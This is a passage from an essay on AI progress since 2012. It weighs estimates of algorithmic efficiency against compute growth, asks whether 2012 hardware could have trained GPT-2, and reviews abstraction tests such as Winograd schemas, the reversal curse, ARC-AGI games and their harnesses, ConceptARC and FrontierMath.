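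They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the gap grew with scale. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels. Hoffmann's better balance between model size and amount of text multiplies the 2023 gain by 3.7, and everything else they included multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360 times. The switch to transformers and Hoffmann's balance account for 88 per cent of the doublings in that total.

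If this is right, the transformer became several times more valuable between 2017 and 2023 without anyone having to improve it. A statistician who measures progress by date would count this gain as new ideas, even though companies were mostly running the same idea on larger computers. The shares of ideas and computing power also don't simply add up, because part of the gain appears only when both are present.

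*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme formula for this:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is a system's capability, T is its training compute, and A is the quality of its methods, which helps only up to the amount of compute available. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000.

| Change | A | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Ten times better methods | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
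| Ten times more compute | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the better methods are added first, they contribute nothing, and the whole hundredfold gain is attributed to compute. If compute is added first, each contributes a factor of ten. In Karpathy's experiment the two improvements overlapped, so together they did less than the sum of what each did alone. Here they do more than that sum, but in both cases the share attributed to each depends on the order.

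The measured growth in efficiency also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers, improved so that each token uses only part of the network. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

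The weak point of this work is how far it extrapolates the curves. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the estimate for 2023 applies to more than 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI quotes a total factor above 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP from the same research, so the result is sensitive to the exact curve and its endpoint. Few people have studied how to train very large LSTMs, and they might have worked better with more practice. Other estimates of the transformer's value are much lower. Ho and colleagues statistically estimated a factor of about 7, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 10 to 50 at large scale.

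Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better training text, which may have mattered more than any change to the networks. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026 by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, combined network designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period. Patel and Han trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP each. The newest text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newest design as much as using 3.7 times. Multiplying these gives 44, but the newest text and design together helped only as much as about 15 times the compute. Some of the difference may be noise, since the models were scored on fairly easy tests.

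The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. To make the 2025 collection, researchers trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model, and kept those. This is a good idea, but it is not about how thinking works, which is the kind of idea Deutsch thought was missing. Patel and Han also warn that small models benefit most from careful selection, while a large one can learn from almost anything. They suspect that better designs mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which their small experiments could not measure.

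### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Another approach is to choose a task that machines can already do and track the least compute needed to do it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reported that by 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. They thought this might greatly understate progress, because it leaves out the ideas that make new abilities possible. If older methods would have needed an absurd amount of compute to reach an ability, the calculated saving is astronomical but not very meaningful.

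Two estimates from December 2025 apply this approach to recent language models, and they differ by up to a factor of ten. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of its methods. To find k, they needed families of models that a company had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had three such families, all made by Meta, with twelve models in total. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models:

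e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year, but a small change in k would change this estimate a lot because k is in the exponent. Taken separately, the three families give yearly reductions by factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

The other estimate comes from MIRI, the group formerly called the Singularity Institute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher took a series of scores on a combined test and, for each score, drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median result was that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 each year. An average weighted toward the scores he trusted most gave a factor of about 60, and the individual lines ranged from about 2 to 30,000.

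These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and Denain's team wanted to know how much better methods improve the most capable models. Scher wanted to know how quickly other developers can match an existing result, which is easier. They can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called *distillation*. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance and took 3 per cent of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the original. Ho and Denain's team tried to exclude distilled models, while Scher included them because developers who are catching up do have this advantage.

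Wasteful models can also distort the lines. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, with about a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI had obviously not made its methods five times as efficient in a month, a rate that would compound to 244 million times (5^12) in a year. One reader objected that two wasteful models had produced Scher's results. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16, though the weighted average fell to 44. The reader accepted this but still thought the estimates were too high, because developers of later models are more likely to have trained them with the tests in mind.

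Reasoning models cause a further problem, because they reduce the compute needed for training by using more for each answer. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The later one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate equivalent to a fortyfold reduction per year. But it generated so many more tokens that it cost more to use.

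| Estimate | What it measures | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Network design and text, in small models | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly network design, extended to large models | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | All of pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most capable recent models | 6 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with recent models | 16 to 60 times |

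Ho's own best guess is now about a tenfold gain a year, and he would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 50 times. Even when estimates agree, they may not support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, discusses three sources that all put the halving time at six to eight months, but argues that two are about training models and the third is about running them.

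### Could Titan have trained GPT-2?

All these methods measure ideas by the computing power they save. It is also worth asking what the computing power of 2012 could have done with later ideas. Titan, the fastest computer at the end of that year, ran at 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A common estimate for training GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, is 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If Titan had worked at 30 per cent of its measured speed, the training would have taken

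1.5 × 10^21 ÷ (0.3 × 1.8 × 10^16) ≈ 280,000 seconds

or a little over three days. GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have taken about 21 months, and GPT-4 more than a century.

The figure for GPT-3 is fairly solid. The model has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which at six operations per weight per token gives 3.2 × 10^23 operations. The figure for GPT-2 is less certain. With 1.5 billion weights, one pass through its roughly 9 billion tokens of training text would have taken only 8 × 10^19 operations, or about four hours on Titan, so the estimate is right only if OpenAI ran through the text about 18 times.

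The 30 per cent is a guess. The standard speed test used 64-bit numbers, but 32-bit numbers are precise enough for training, and Titan's graphics chips handled those about three times as fast. But each chip had only 6 gigabytes of memory, and GPT-2's weights alone would have filled it. The programmers would have had to split the network across chips, which would have spent much of their time waiting for each other. At 10 per cent of the measured speed, training GPT-2 would have taken ten days and training GPT-3 more than five years.

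But the transformer did not exist in 2012. If it cuts the computing needed by a factor of 7, an older network could have matched GPT-2 after about three weeks on Titan. If the factor is 352, this would have taken three years. Matching GPT-3 would have taken about 12 years or 620 years, respectively. So whether the transformer was necessary or only very useful depends on which estimate is right.

Getting enough text was a smaller obstacle. In 2009, Halevy and colleagues described a corpus of a trillion words from the web. That was more than enough for either model, though someone would have had to select the better pages.

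The most important thing missing was probably a reason to try. Titan belonged to a public laboratory that used it for scientific simulations, and training a program to predict the next word would have seemed an odd use of the whole machine. Researchers did not yet have the scaling curves that later justified runs of this size. A single run would also not have been enough. If getting the design right had taken a hundred runs, they would have occupied all of Titan for most of a year.

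In 2012, people therefore lacked mainly the knowledge to build GPT-2, while for GPT-4 they clearly lacked both the knowledge and the computing power. But they gained much of that knowledge by experimenting on computers that kept getting faster and cheaper, so it would be misleading to credit it to ideas alone.

### Do faster computers help people find ideas?

Goertzel argued in 2012 that slow hardware holds back the search for ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly points out that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to test new methods. Peter Barnett looked for direct evidence of this effect.

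*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to pre-training in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute was used to develop each one. For the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, which is slower than the growth of the largest training runs. Barnett also found that half of the 36 would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

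This suggests that researchers don't need the largest computers to have useful ideas. But it is less of a problem for Goertzel than it seems. Training GPT-2 took about 3,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and eight H100s are roughly 2,400 times as fast as Krizhevsky's two cards. A limit that is tight now would have allowed far more computing power than a graduate student had in 2012. The other half of the improvements could not have been made within those limits. Counting improvements also treats them all as equal, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two.

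Some ideas also look unimpressive until someone tries them on a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods could make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers with small computers would discard them. Reasoning training would probably have been of little use with GPT-2, which would almost never have produced a correct solution for the training to reward. Someone who tried it in 2019 could have concluded from a well-run experiment that it didn't work. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

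It remains unclear how well extra researchers could make up for less compute. If the two are good substitutes, a laboratory with ten times as many researchers could choose its experiments more carefully and progress nearly as fast on the same machines. If they aren't, the extra researchers would mostly wait for their turn on the computers. The evidence that many gains appear only at scale suggests they are poor substitutes. But as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes, researchers may have found ideas that suit large computers because the computers they used kept getting larger. If computing power had stayed fixed, they might have looked for different ideas, and nobody knows how good those would have been.

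Hardware also affects which ideas succeed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are a good example, since researchers knew about back-propagation decades before they had cheap graphics cards to run it on.

The transformer probably benefited in the same way. An LSTM must process the tokens of a text one at a time, so most of a graphics chip sits idle unless the chip works on many texts at once. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text together. It would lose this advantage on a computer that could do only one operation at a time. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than time, so their estimates leave the advantage out.

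Once an idea becomes dominant, manufacturers design chips to suit it, and competing ideas fall further behind. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of text diffusion, in which a model gradually refines noise into a whole passage instead of writing one token at a time. Text diffusion might prove better in the long run, but companies have much more reason to improve chips for transformers. Hooker expected specialised chips to make it increasingly expensive to explore unusual ideas.

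Supporters of almost any failed approach can say that it had the wrong hardware, and that claim is usually impossible to check. Goertzel's design combined several kinds of program that had to interrupt and correct each other, which is very different from the uniform arithmetic that graphics chips do well. The design may have been bad, or it may have needed a kind of computer that nobody had a commercial reason to build.

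## Can machines now think abstractly?

Better methods and bigger computers have raised AI models' scores on almost every test. But a high score doesn't always mean that a model can find a rule and use it beyond the examples it learned from. The critics of 2012 named several things a thinking machine should be able to do. Machines have since done much of this, but it has turned out to be weaker evidence of thinking than people expected.

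### Trophies and suitcases

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wrote questions like the one about the trophy and the suitcase so that a program would need common sense to answer them. For years no program could, and at a contest in 2016 no entry did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the standard collection came in 2018, at 57.1 per cent. By November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1 per cent.

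Two of the test's three designers, together with Marcus, later helped to write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that solving these questions doesn't show that a program has common sense, let alone intelligence. Other people had warned the designers about this from the start. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the test would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student could crack it with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

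"The Winograd Schema Challenge" assumed that a program able to answer questions about suitcases, sacks of potatoes and college fees would know a great deal else. This is a reasonable assumption about people, but a language model can learn a lot from reading about what fits into what and still lack other knowledge that any adult has. The rule that counting words must not give the answer away was also hard to enforce, because nobody could say which collection of text to count in. Davis could write only about three good questions an hour, so the set of questions stayed small. The trophy question has since appeared in hundreds of articles, so a current model has almost certainly read the answer.

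The 2019 result is still some evidence of abstract thought. Changing one word in a question reverses the right answer, so a model that scores 90 per cent must be using that word. The 2019 model had probably learned something general about containers, but the test couldn't show how far its knowledge extended beyond that.

### A famous photograph

In 2023 OpenAI showed GPT-4 a picture of a smartphone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging socket. The model explained that the joke was the mismatch between the outdated plug and the small modern phone. This required recognising the objects, knowing what each is for and seeing why nobody would connect them. Those abilities cover a good part of Karpathy's list from 2012.

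Karpathy's photograph of Obama and the scale is no longer a good test, because people have explained the joke in print so often. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) even gives the date and the name of the man being weighed, Marvin Nicholson. A model that recognises the picture can repeat an explanation without working out who can see what. A fair test would need a new photograph with a joke that nobody has written about.

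### Tom Cruise's mother

Marcus had doubted that neural networks would grasp relations such as "sibling" and "identical to". Someone who learns that Ann is Bob's sibling also knows that Bob is Ann's. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often fail to reverse facts in this way. GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but reversed questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33 per cent of the time.

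Many more people write about Tom Cruise than about his mother, so the researchers also ran an experiment with invented people. They trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then asked who directed the film. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

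The cause resembles the fault in Marcus's network for copying binary numbers. Training adjusts the weights to make the film's title likely after the director's name. The model never has to predict the name after the title, so training doesn't make the name more likely there. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem remains even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

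As with the copying network, changing the method helps where more of the same training doesn't. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which predicts each token from the ones before it, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks. GLM scored about 80 per cent on one version of the test, and Llama scored 0.

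The curse affects facts that a model has to recall from its training. If the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in the question, a model can usually turn it around, so it has the idea that "is" works in both directions. These experiments also came before reasoning models. A reasoning model could find the right answer by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, much as a person might, but the underlying fault would remain.

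### Chollet's grids

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a different kind of test in 2019. He argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough training examples or programming. A program that beats everyone at Go may be unable to learn anything else. Chollet wanted his test to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill from little experience.

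His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. In one of them, each example shows a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in every row. In the matching answer, the whole row is red if the grey cell was on the left, yellow if it was in the middle and green if it was on the right. The solver sees a few such pairs, then has to produce the exact answer for a new grid.

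Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help much. Each puzzle also gives only a few examples, too few for ordinary statistics. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only a basic sense of objects, shapes and counting. Solving one is close to abstract thought as defined here.

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. Chollet reported that they went from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024, a period in which the computing power used to train the leading models grew at least seventyfold. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that even the latest language models still do poorly on these puzzles if they answer without reasoning first. (Chollet co-founded the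 organisation, which runs the tests.)

Two newer methods did much better. In the 2024 contest, the best program adjusted its weights using each puzzle's examples before answering, and scored about 54 per cent. That December, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent, or 88 per cent when it used about 172 times as much computing power per puzzle. People average 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set.

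| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Search through hand-written operations | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Training on each puzzle's examples | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, early version | 76–88% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
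| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Some of these rows use different hidden puzzles, so small differences in score mean little. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes, up from 30 seconds. The best models passed 90 per cent little more than a year after its release.

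### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or even the aim. The player has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

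The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

score for a level = (human moves ÷ model's moves)^2

Someone who takes ten times as many moves as the human baseline therefore gets 1 per cent. The score for a level can't go far above 100 per cent, and later levels count for more. To save money, testers stop a model once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline. A model that finished every level just before this cut-off would score 4 per cent, so a model that scores 0.50 per cent must have failed most levels.

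The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. The foundation left out any game that didn't meet this standard. OpenAI estimates from the records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best AI score of 0.37 per cent in March 2026, which the foundation revised to 0.50 per cent in April. Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a different harness.

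### What the model remembers between moves

A *harness* is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it writes in its replies, but the private reasoning behind those replies is lost after every move. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters.

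OpenAI reran the public games with two features its products normally use. The model kept its private reasoning, and the software summarised the record when it got too long, instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The foundation now also tests models with a Provider Adapter harness, which allows such features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning, of which these are four:

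| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did better at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. So it could evidently work out the rules, and its main difficulty in the Standard test was keeping track of what it had learned. (Oddly, in the Standard harness a little reasoning was worse than none.) People don't lose their thoughts after every move, so the adapter is a better test of whether Astra can learn these games. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help.

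Headlines compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8. But memory doesn't explain all of the improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games when it had similar features.

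A harness can also contain much or all of the solution. One that researchers at Duke University built for a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The strategy its designers had supplied didn't carry over. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software made for the test. That distinction seems right, and Astra's adapter is acceptable under it.

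Astra's play with the adapter is hard to dismiss. At maximum effort it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so it can't have been trying moves at random. With the Standard harness, it wrote notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and which changes to make in what order. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

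### Had the models practised?

Chollet designed the puzzles so that nobody could prepare for them, but companies have had years to try. They can use a model to generate millions of puzzles in the same style and train it on them by reinforcement learning, since a program can check the answers. A new puzzle may then closely resemble one the model has already solved. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, deliberately or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the usual codes in ARC puzzles, although nobody had mentioned the codes or ARC.

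The third test, ARC-AGI-3, is harder to prepare for because the public games are only samples and the hidden ones mostly use different mechanics. Still, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

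Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't see Anthropic's training data. The evidence is weak, since it comes from only a couple of games and concerns Opus 5 rather than Astra. But one would expect this result if the model had gained more from practising one kind of game than from getting better at learning games in general.

### Right answers, wrong rules

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who once worked with Hofstadter on analogies, has studied how people and models solve such puzzles. Her group built a simpler set called ConceptARC, organised around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) found that people did far better than the machines. Later that year, in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*,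 Mitchell (2023) found that GPT-4 still did much worse than people, and that a version given pictures did worse than one given the grids as text.

Two years later, OpenAI's o3 got 77 per cent of the answers right when given the grids as tables of numbers, compared with 73 per cent for people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also asked three models to state the rule they had used, and compared each stated rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended.

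In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule gave a wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second smallest of the rarest numbers and got the right answer by luck.

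About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people saw coloured pictures and might also have looked for patterns in the numbers if they had seen only tables of numbers. The group also couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave with their correct answers. A few examples always fit many rules, so a rule the designers didn't intend isn't necessarily a bad one. But a rule that depends on green being coded as 3 will fail if somebody renumbers the colours, so it is less abstract in an important way.

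The models had the opposite problem with pictures. Without tools, o3 got only 5.6 per cent of the answers right. When it could write programs to analyse the image, it got 29 per cent right, but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. It sometimes understood what to do but miscounted the cells. Grading only the final grid would therefore give the model too much credit for text and too little for pictures.

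### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule should be able to use it in more than one way. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) turned each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle into five tasks. The model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid.

Five leading models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of them. On 50 new puzzles that the group wrote, they passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent. Part of the drop comes from requiring success on every task, because a solver who gets each task right 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. People who understand a rule also sometimes colour in the wrong cell. Most of the models used little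 reasoning effort, and nobody gave the five tasks to a comparable group of people.

When the models wrote a correct program for a puzzle, they often still got its other tasks wrong. The group describes this as models contradicting their own rule. But each task was a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see the program it had written and had to find the rule again. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. This looks more like a model that finds the right rule on some attempts and misses it on others than one that ignores a rule it understands.

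*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency in another way, using 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. It tested models that anyone can download, which are weaker than the best commercial ones. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids for 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten for only 23 per cent. It did well with ideas such as "centre", at 83 per cent, and badly with "same and different", at 36 per cent, which is consistent with Marcus's view.

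The model got an average of 63 per cent of the grids right. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got all ten grids right for only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. Instead, the mistakes were concentrated in certain puzzles, as they would be if the model had inferred some rules fully and others only partly.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the list of numbers that each layer of a model produces while reading a puzzle. They counted two puzzles as close together if their lists were similar. The early layers of Qwen3.5-27B grouped puzzles by how the grids looked. In the middle layers, puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring, tended to be closer together, even when they looked quite different. In 73 per cent of comparisons, a puzzle that shared an operation with a given puzzle was closer to it than one that didn't, where chance would give 50 per cent.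 Comparing only puzzles that looked alike reduced the figure to 72 per cent.

So the network represents something more abstract than colours and shapes. It isn't clear whether the network uses this information to solve the puzzle, though, since the study only measured what information the network contained.

Another of their experiments shows that a network can do well on these puzzles through practice, without being able to think about anything else. They trained a tiny network, with 18 million weights, only on these puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 18 per cent of the test grids right. With 24 examples, it got 77 per cent, more than any of the reasoning models, which had seen only three.

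### The illusion of thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a public argument about whether reasoning models reason at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easy versions, reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest.

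*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared in reply within days. Its human author thanks the model Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. The paper argues that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Moving n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen, and the models had a limit on how much they could write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, and models scored zero for not solving them.

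The reply is right about these faults. Even without a limit, a model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would finish ten discs in about a third of its attempts and fifteen practically never. So a collapse to zero can come from rare slips and doesn't show that the model has reached a limit of understanding. Someone who understands the puzzle can write a short program to list the moves, and it would be fairer to accept such a program as a solution.

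But the reply doesn't explain one of the Apple group's findings. A model could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The length of the answer can't be the reason. The Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, while larger river-crossing puzzles are rare, so the models may have relied partly on solutions they had already seen. However, these models date from early 2025, and Astra's results on unfamiliar games make it doubtful that this weakness is as serious now.

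### Research mathematics

FrontierMath, compiled by Epoch AI, is a test that uses very difficult mathematics problems instead of coloured grids. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains problems that could take a specialist weeks. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 98 per cent.

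OpenAI reported this figure itself, and it also paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems. A right answer doesn't establish that the model could prove it, because a mathematician can sometimes guess the right number from a pattern without knowing why it is right. Still, a rise from 5 to 98 per cent in fourteen months is far too large to be explained by lucky guesses.

New theorems would be stronger evidence, because a machine can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. In July 2026 OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any single line is removed, it contains a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice. OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing problems.

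These are also the company's own claims, and they are harder to check than a FrontierMath score. A long proof can look convincing but contain a false step, so mathematicians have to check it line by line, or somebody has to translate it into a formal language that a program can check. Even a correct proof doesn't show how much the people at OpenAI contributed by choosing the problem, suggesting an approach or throwing away hundreds of failed attempts.

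### Abstraction or coverage?

The models may now be doing what Chollet's puzzles were meant to require, finding a general rule and applying it to something new. Alternatively, they may have practised on so much material that hardly anything is new to them, and may be trying combinations of familiar patterns until one fits.

The second reading explains why models do worse on freshly written puzzles and unfamiliar combinations of rules, and why Gemini knew the colour codes. The foundation argued something similar in the spring of 2026, saying that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge of a subject and a person's is not. But people also rely on what they know. A chess master can remember the position of nearly every piece after a glance at a real game, but does little better than a beginner when the pieces are placed at random.

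Astra is much harder to explain on the second reading. The hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, and Astra usually needed fewer moves than people did. If it was searching, it did most of this in its reasoning before it moved, using a description of the game that it had worked out itself. That is a large part of what people do when they think about a new problem.

The two readings also overlap. A model trained on millions of puzzles that involve moving, recolouring and counting may have learned these operations in a general form that lets it combine them in new ways. People presumably get their abstractions from experience too. On the definition used here, then, the best machines can now think abstractly about puzzles with definite rules, though they seem to do it less reliably than a person who had understood the same rule. It is still an open question whether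 they can create explanations in Deutsch's sense, where no program can check the answer.

Better experiments could further distinguish the two readings. Researchers could write a new kind of puzzle after a model has finished training, keep it private and compare how much people's and models' scores fall when the rules combine in unusual ways. They could renumber the colours or replace them with letters, which should make no difference to anyone who has understood the rule. They could also give the five tasks of PotARCin to ordinary people as a baseline for the models.

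The most direct experiment would change the network itself. Mondorf and colleagues suggest shifting a model's internal representation of one puzzle towards the group for puzzles that need a different operation. If a model asked to recolour a shape then moves it instead, the model is using the abstraction to solve the puzzle. If nothing changes, the groups may be a by-product, with the model solving the puzzle in some other way.

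## Have researchers changed their minds?

Fewer researchers have changed their minds than one might expect after training compute grew a billionfold. The surveys are hard to compare, but experts seem to expect human-level AI sooner than they used to. Most of those asked in 2025 still doubted that bigger versions of existing systems would be enough. Most of the people who argued about this in 2012 have said what they think now, and several believe that events have proved them right.

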